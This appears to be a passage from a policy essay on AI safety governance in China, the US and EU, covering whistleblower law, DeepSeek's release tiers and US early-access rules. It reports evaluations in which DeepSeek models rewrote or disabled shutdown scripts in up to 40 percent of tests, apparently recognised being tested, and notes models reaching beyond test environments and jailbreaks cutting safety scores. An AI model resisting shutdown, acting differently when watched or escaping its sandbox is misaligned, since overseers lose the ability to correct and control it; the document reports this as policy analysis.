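Hubinger's reply is perhaps more remarkable than the resignation, because he still worked there. A Soviet reactor designer who publicly agreed with such a critic would have been in serious trouble. But a company can tolerate criticism without acting on it. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down in the same month, and it's unclear whether the resignation influenced the company's decisions.

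On 3 October David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson objected that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted the kind of care taken at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, a claim that is hard to assess from outside.

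Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. There is no reported link to Robinson's departure, and a company has to protect some secrets. Still, employees who read about the dismissals might reasonably become more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many employees left, the companies would lose talent and some of their respectability, but they would also lose the people most likely to notice a hidden danger and object to it. People who leave can describe the culture they saw but can't report what happens afterward. The case for leaving is therefore strongest where internal objections already achieve nothing.

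### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. A catastrophic risk has to involve something like more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Employees can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and brief their directors every quarter. These briefings exclude any director whom the warning accuses, which addresses the problem of a superior who shares the blame.

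The act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. A general complaint about a broken culture may also fall short of the "specific and substantial danger" that the act requires. Other California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but building a dangerous model may be legal.

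The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects staff, contractors and job applicants who report a breach of the laws it covers, either inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go to the press if the authorities don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the directive has protected people who report those breaches since August 2026. An employee in San Francisco could use the channel but, if fired for it, would have trouble using European law to get the job back.

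| | California (SB 53) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can object safely | Employees who manage catastrophic risk | Most people who learn of a breach through work | In principle, people who report to the state |
| Where they can go | Company, attorney general, federal authorities | Company, national authorities, EU AI Office | Company, government departments |
| Whether the law protects going to the press | Not under this act | In some cases | No |

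In 2019 China's cabinet told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations, and the 2023 rules on generative AI let users complain to the authorities about services that break the rules. But no Chinese law appears to give AI developers' employees a specific right to object to a dangerous model, and in practice the state treats warning the public very differently from warning officials. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private online chat about a new illness that looked like SARS. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after a public outcry.

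Chinese AI workers sometimes object, but carefully. In July 2025 someone claiming to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long complaint on GitHub, alleging that colleagues had passed off rivals' models as their own. Huawei had already denied copying. The complaint was about honesty, not catastrophic risk, but the writer still stayed anonymous and used an American website. No researcher at a leading Chinese developer appears to have resigned over safety as publicly as Coxon did. Researchers there may be less worried about safety or more afraid to speak out, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

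### Leaving, publishing and finding another job

A legal right to raise concerns is more useful to someone who can easily find another job. California courts won't enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher who falls out with one company can often join another within weeks. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. In China, companies can bar senior staff and others who know trade secrets from joining a rival for up to two years if they pay compensation. Press reports in 2025 said that some DeepSeek employees had also had to hand in their passports. China has dozens of developers, so a dissenter there still has plenty of possible employers. But the party has influence over many of them, and all of them might be reluctant to hire someone who had embarrassed it.

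Companies in a concentrated industry can make it hard for employees to leave even without state involvement. Between about 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google, Intel and other technology companies agreed not to approach one another's employees. The US Justice Department ended the arrangement, and in 2015 four of the companies paid $415 million to settle the employees' claims. A few AI developers could make a similar agreement much more easily than dozens could, and might present it as a way to protect dangerous secrets.

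A single national project would combine both problems. The closest American precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left it in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. Security officials suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell colleagues why he was leaving. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until Japan had heard the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. When Szilard later tried to publish it, the army stopped him on grounds of secrecy.

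Wartime secrecy was stricter than a peacetime AI project's would probably be, and American law has changed since. Intelligence staff can now take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. They generally can't take classified information to a newspaper, and they lack the ordinary protections of other federal employees. A national AI project could improve on this system by letting staff report to members of Congress who have security clearance and their own technical advisers, and by leaving most safety findings unclassified. Dissenters would have no domestic competitor to move to, so the project's designers would have to guarantee their pay and careers in some other way.

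## How China steers its AI companies on safety

Few Chinese AI companies could defy Beijing for long, so their work on safety depends heavily on what Beijing orders. The government's binding rules mostly concern what AI systems show the public, including political content. To address dangerous capabilities, it has relied on guidance, pledges and research institutes.

### Registering algorithms and models

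The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. Since March 2022, companies have had ten working days after launch to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rule mainly affects news feeds, shopping sites and short-video apps.

A stricter rule followed for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer such a service to the Chinese public has had to assess its safety and file the model with the CAC, which works much like a licence. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. The rule doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so it doesn't cover using a model to build the next one, which is the use Amodei wants to delay by law.

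A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test, in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power and promoting terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

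The 31 risks don't include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or a model resisting being switched off. Chinese researchers do study those dangers, so foreigners can easily miss the omission. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city government supports, published a paper in English that tested Chinese and Western models for similar hazards and left out political content. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us." Lingua Sinica, a newsletter about Chinese media, objected that the Communist Party's idea of safety accounts for a substantial part of the CAC's tests. Clark and Lingua Sinica can both be right, because the laboratory and the regulator have different jobs.

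The CAC could still use the filing system to address dangerous capabilities later. It already has a register of public services and a procedure for refusing one, and the companies employ people to prepare the tests. Adding questions about weapons would be fairly easy, but judging the answers would take experts whom a content regulator may not have.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling rules show most clearly how quickly Chinese companies follow an order. The CAC and three other agencies published them on 14 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. A service that generates content must add a label that people can notice, such as a caption on a picture, and hide another in the file's metadata. Platforms where people post content must look for the hidden label and warn viewers if a post is, or probably is, AI-generated. A compulsory national standard sets the format. Around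 1 September, WeChat, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Weibo and DeepSeek announced how they would comply.

| Rule | Published | Took effect | First visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | January 2022 | March 2022 | CAC lists the first 30 algorithms, August 2022 |
| Generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | First approved chatbots open to the public, end of August 2023 |
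| Labelling | March 2025 | September 2025 | Big platforms announce their labels, September 2025 |

By contrast, GSM's stronger cipher had no deadline and took more than a decade to spread. But announcing a labelling feature is much easier for a platform than making sure every post is labelled correctly, because users can crop out a caption or strip a file's metadata.

Enforcement began before the labelling rules took effect. In April 2025 the CAC started a campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets included unregistered services and missing labels. By June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of content and penalised 3,700 accounts. In February 2026 it said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content and removed more than 540,000 items. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified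 during the year, driven by labelling and new rules for particular sectors.

These are the regulator's own counts, and they don't show what share of AI-generated posts carries a label. Given the size of the platforms, the 540,000 items seem more likely to be a tiny part of the unlabelled content than most of it. A rise in penalties, like the extra incident reports from French reactors, could come from more violations or from better checking. Labels are useful against fraud and fake news and help officials trace who made something, but they don't limit what a model can help a criminal do.

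### Guidance, pledges and a missing law

China's official guidance covers dangerous capabilities. A standards committee that works with the CAC published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a second version a year later and a third in September 2026. The second version discusses AI escaping human control, people using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and open-weight models passing on their flaws to systems built from them. Its recommendations are not binding on companies.

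In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and be more transparent. Like the American chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, they faced no set penalty for falling short.

Several state institutes test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* calls it the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates, partly because the AI Industry Alliance persuades companies to take part. The 2026 round includes a test of how autonomously AI writes code.

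In July 2026 a second institute under the same ministry began recruiting companies to help build another benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2024 standard, so it probably includes many of the same risks. One of its six dimensions is "value alignment", which could mean alignment with the Party's values, the developer's intentions or both.

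China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China abroad and did not itself test models. It is a network of existing bodies, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which do run tests, though their quality is sometimes unclear. Using a network meant the government didn't have to choose one institution over the others. The association gives a platform to senior experts who worry about catastrophic risks, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, but it can't compel companies to do anything.

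A general AI law could give such a body legal powers. China's cabinet planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, then left it out of its plan for 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to better monitoring of AI risks, but China still had no general AI law at the start of December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding on companies | Main concern |
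|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | Yes | Influence on public opinion |
| Filing of generative AI services | Yes | Political and other harmful content |
| Labelling | Yes | Deception and tracing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Many risks, including dangerous capabilities |
| Industry commitments | No | General safety practice |

### How few test results the companies publish

The companies' promise of more transparency has had little visible effect. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813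 models.

The 3.6 percent figure may make the companies look worse than they are. It includes many small models and variants of the same model, which hardly need separate reports, and it goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such tests. A share of only the most capable models since 2025 would be more informative. A comparison with American practice would require applying the same method to American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish a safety report with a major model, but a fair count would also have to include their minor releases.

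The count also misses private testing, which must be common in China because every company with a registered chatbot has had to test it against the 31 risks and give the results to the CAC. The regulator therefore knows much more than the public about how these models handle political questions. It's unclear whether it also knows more about their dangerous capabilities, since the filing standard doesn't require companies to test for them. It's harder to excuse that only nine models had results at launch, because open weights can't be recalled if a later test goes badly.

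### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage what it calls systemic risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) lists four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. DeepSeek compares each new model with the best models already available and puts it in one of three tiers.

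| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, extra safeguards, tests without server-side filters, committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

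A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Each risk area has its own tier, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking still faces the strict rules for cyberattacks. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

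DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and whether to publish its weights. On its own servers, DeepSeek can filter dangerous requests, but the filters don't come with the downloaded weights. It therefore promises to turn the filters off when testing any model it wants to publish.

One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a more dangerous model, the ceiling for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can publish an equally or almost equally dangerous model without any red-line analysis. There is some logic to this, since another model of the same kind adds less danger than the first. But if several developers adopted the same rule, each risky release would loosen the limits on all the other developers.

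DeepSeek's internal ethics committee has to approve L2 and L3 releases. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the committee has at least seven members, from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek does require the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them, though both presumably answer to the same executives.

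Outsiders can only partly check whether DeepSeek follows its safety policy. Anyone can test a model, but only after its release. With each release, DeepSeek will state which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. But it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, and it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. An outsider could therefore show that a model is dangerous without being able to show that DeepSeek broke its policy.

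### The evaluation that came first

About a week earlier, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, had published a test that DeepSeek had commissioned of its V4 Pro model. The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the August version with the April version and with models from Z.AI, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. It covered five areas, treating biological and chemical risks separately.

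The model was less capable than the best open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, including ones related to laboratory troubleshooting. Its safety had improved a lot since April, but attackers who adapted their prompts to get around its safeguards cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters recovered 18 to 47 of those points, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

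The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases when tested without filters and in 12 percent with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown test, so these figures may not predict its behaviour in real use.

Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a similar result for a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, found that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after being warned that shutdown was imminent. When the testers told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. The drop is encouraging, but a safe system should allow shutdown without being told to.

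If DeepSeek's tiers had existed in August, V4 Pro would probably have been rated L1 in every area, because its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could then have published it after ordinary safety tests, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The policy distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do, but it bases the tiers on what the model can do. DeepSeek could therefore publish a model that resists shutdown in 40 percent of tests without that analysis or approval, if the model weren't yet good enough at anything else to be dangerous.

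Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself. DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and had no right to review or block the findings. This is better than the old arrangement for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but DeepSeek still chose its tester and can choose a different one next time. Concordia AI also tested through DeepSeek's API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model and read its answers, so it couldn't see how DeepSeek had trained the model.

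Other Chinese developers have begun to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Tencent had two firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. Both cases came after the period SemiAnalysis counted, so its figures may already be a little out of date.

### Orders, markets and experts

DeepSeek's policy appears to have at least three origins, and parts of it resemble documents by different authors. The red lines come from experts. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first edition, from 2025, defined red lines as outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines as early warning signs that a model is approaching a red line. Concordia AI, a small consultancy, therefore helped write the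 standard and then tested a company that later drew on it. This shows that there are few such experts and that they can be very influential.

DeepSeek's ethics committee looks like a response to state rules. Since December 2023, China has required organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, and DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size. The rules also require members from outside the organisation, so DeepSeek may not comply if it invites outsiders only when necessary.

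DeepSeek's list of risks resembles the one in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists four systemic risks that are almost the same as DeepSeek's, except that they also include radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also calls for developers in some cases to publish a summary of their safety framework. DeepSeek has customers in Europe and would have good commercial reasons to look compliant there, but the resemblance is only circumstantial evidence that it had the European rules in mind.

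A direct order from Beijing is the least likely explanation for DeepSeek publishing its policy. On 16 November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. DeepSeek published its policy 17 days later. But Concordia AI's evaluation appeared nine days after the essay and covered a model from August, so DeepSeek almost certainly commissioned it before the essay came out. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that the essay may express only the journal's view and doesn't call for slowing down. The essay could still have encouraged DeepSeek to publish, since discussing a danger is less politically risky for a company once a Party journal has done so.

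Competition also pushes the other way. In September, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a widely read blog post about helping to build systems that would soon do his job better than he could. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation that if he slowed down, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu works in a state-directed industry, but his reasoning is the same as in the race model. He also broke off a sentence about communism because he was afraid it wouldn't get past the censors.

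### Could Beijing turn its guidance into orders?

China arguably has nearly everything it needs to spread a safety standard quickly: a register of models, a framework describing the dangers, state institutes with tests, and companies used to obeying the government. When the government decided that AI-generated content needed labels, the big platforms had a labeling system within six months. If it decided that every frontier model needed a biological-weapons test before release, it could use the same institutions without waiting for a legislature.

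Beijing's priorities and the number of organisations involved could weaken any such standard. The CAC softened its 2023 rules after companies and scholars objected, and the cabinet let the AI law fall behind schedule. Two institutes under one ministry are working on separate benchmarks. Some cities pay local companies a bonus when a model completes its filing, which gives officials a reason to want models to pass. Provinces had a similar reason to be lenient with coal mines whose taxes they kept.

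Beijing has shown that it can get fast compliance when a rule concerns public content and costs companies fairly little. It hasn't issued a binding order on dangerous capabilities, so it is unknown whether it could get fast compliance there too. China's coal targets suggest that companies and officials would respond to such an order, but that some of the compliance they reported would not be real.

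The main doubt is whether Beijing wants to slow its own companies. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that in September the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". The government has also supported open-weight models, though *Beyond DeepSeek* (Stanford HAI, 2025) cautions that this may not last. By July 2026 Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026). Its motive seems to have been rivalry with the United States. Such controls would keep dangerous weights off the internet, but they would also stop outsiders from testing Chinese models, which is currently the best check on them.

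### What it costs a company to refuse

China's rules on content and its standards for dangerous capabilities differ on all the measures that matter for coordination.

| | Public content | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months from order to adoption | Two years from the industry pledge to DeepSeek's policy |
| Disclosure | Test results go to the regulator | Few published results |
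| Outside testing | The regulator reviews filings | Firms that developers hire, and anyone who downloads the weights |
| Cost of refusing | Losing the Chinese market | No set legal penalty |

The consequences of refusing probably explain most of the difference in speed. Shortly before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, even Apple, one of the world's richest companies, complied by removing about 100 apps offering services like ChatGPT from its Chinese app store. A Chinese developer with no registered chatbot would lose hundreds of millions of potential users at home, and the authorities could also make trouble for its other businesses.

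A developer that skipped a biological-weapons test would face nothing comparable. If DeepSeek ignored its own tiers but broke no other rule, it would mainly risk embarrassment and perhaps losing some foreign customers. Its policy is therefore about as enforceable as American companies' voluntary frameworks.

The state's power also limits what the committee can decide. If Beijing told DeepSeek to keep the weights of its strongest models private, the company would almost certainly obey, even if the committee thought they were safe to publish. The company would find it just as hard to refuse an order to publish dangerous weights.

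## How the United States and Europe steer their AI companies on safety

During 2026 the US government gained a lot of influence over when American companies release AI models, without a controlling stake in any of them or a new law from Congress. It used early access to models, export controls, military contracts and a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies. The European Union relied on a binding law.

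### Early access for the government

In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws in software that only selected organisations could use it. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, partly because it might slow American companies competing with China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

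Under the final text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, helps develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

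All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. A compulsory scheme would probably need an act of Congress. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

The NSA's tests cover only cyberattacks, so they would miss a model that helped someone make a biological weapon or deceived its developers. The Commerce Department's CAISI already tests models before release if companies agree, and according to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024. China's regulators began with political content and Trump's order with hacking, so each government seems to have started with the danger it felt most directly.

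### Eighteen days without Fable 5

By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could ensure compliance only by switching off both models for all its customers.

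The letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, and it said the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly every new release by any developer. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders can't check the government's side because, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the details remain classified or disputed.

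The jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange jailbreaks. If telling officials about a jailbreak can take a company's best model off the market within hours, developers have a reason to share fewer jailbreaks with each other.

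The legal basis for the licence requirement was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce imposed it through a confidential notice to one company. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the notice covered foreigners from every country. Under export law, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export only if the technology is "released", for example by handing over source code. Fable's users see only its answers, not its code or weights.

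Commerce could reply that users can train a copy of a model on its answers (distillation), but its own regulations do not count the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", and a customer sued on 23 June.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. The new version sends blocked requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Free Press Journal). The order may therefore have made Fable somewhat safer, though users had already complained that the original safeguards blocked too much.

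It also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. The wider launch went ahead only after officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects that nobody outside the administration can tell whether it was.

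### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework for early access around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

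On 30 October, officials withheld 30 more records in full, totaling 60 pages and including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). For the framework, they cited exemptions covering classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

The largest developers have apparently read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic unknowns, such as which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share their models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so a ban on sharing would remove a competent outside tester.

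Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. They have a much weaker case for hiding who may take part and what the government does during its 30 days. China publishes the list of 31 risks that its chatbots must be tested for, so a Chinese start-up knows more about its government's tests than an American start-up does.

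### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page agreement on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Under the agreement, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure they don't hack other systems. The hacking condition followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments.

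The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026) describes what they agreed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer of checking | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on the models | Announce a plan and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls on the models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
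| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so all six could meet the January deadline with six different standards. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. Each company chooses its own auditor, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

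Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The task force has also promised to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). But the task force's chairman is the director of national intelligence, and the administration switched off a signatory's best models in June. American nuclear companies also policed each other under the threat of a shutdown, but the NRC's power to close a reactor came from a published law, and companies knew roughly what would trigger a closure.

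| American measure | Binding? | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| June order | No, for developers | Yes |
| Framework for early access | No | No |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | Yes, until 30 June | Only because Bloomberg published it |
| September accord and December dates | No | Yes |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In June the government made Anthropic restrict its models, but in an earlier dispute, which is still in the courts, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work on the condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its conditions, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which lets officials exclude a company's products from military contracts. Congress created that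 power mainly to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, because elected politicians answer for those decisions and a company that can alter its model could interfere with an operation it disliked. Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, and that mass surveillance would violate Americans' basic rights.

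Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

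The argument about control creates a problem for safety, because a developer must be able to change or withdraw a model to correct it. The Commerce Department relied on this ability in June, when it made Anthropic switch off Fable. If the military bought only models that their developers couldn't change, a flaw that appeared later would be harder to fix. The government could avoid this by running its own copy of a model and approving every update, as it does with other military software, but it would need people who could judge the updates.

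The Cairo Review also mentions reports that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are right, the Pentagon was relying on a company it had labelled a security risk, which makes the label look more like a bargaining tactic than a judgment about security.

In this case, state direction worked against a safety limit that a private company defended. Anthropic's limit was not very secure either. The company's executives chose it and could drop it later, and it covered only two uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. With that many suppliers, one company's refusal limits its own model but not necessarily what the military does. A law passed by Congress would bind the military whichever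 model it bought.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside researchers work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff of METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
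| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope |
| What the company can do to their reports | Require narrow redactions, but not veto them | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR is a non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI can complete on its own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Transluce builds tools for examining how they behave, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. Goodfire took investment from Anthropic in 2025, so OpenAI has admitted a company in which its main rival has a financial interest, probably because there are so few such experts.

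Assessors working inside Anthropic can see things that testing a finished model would miss, such as whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait. But its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

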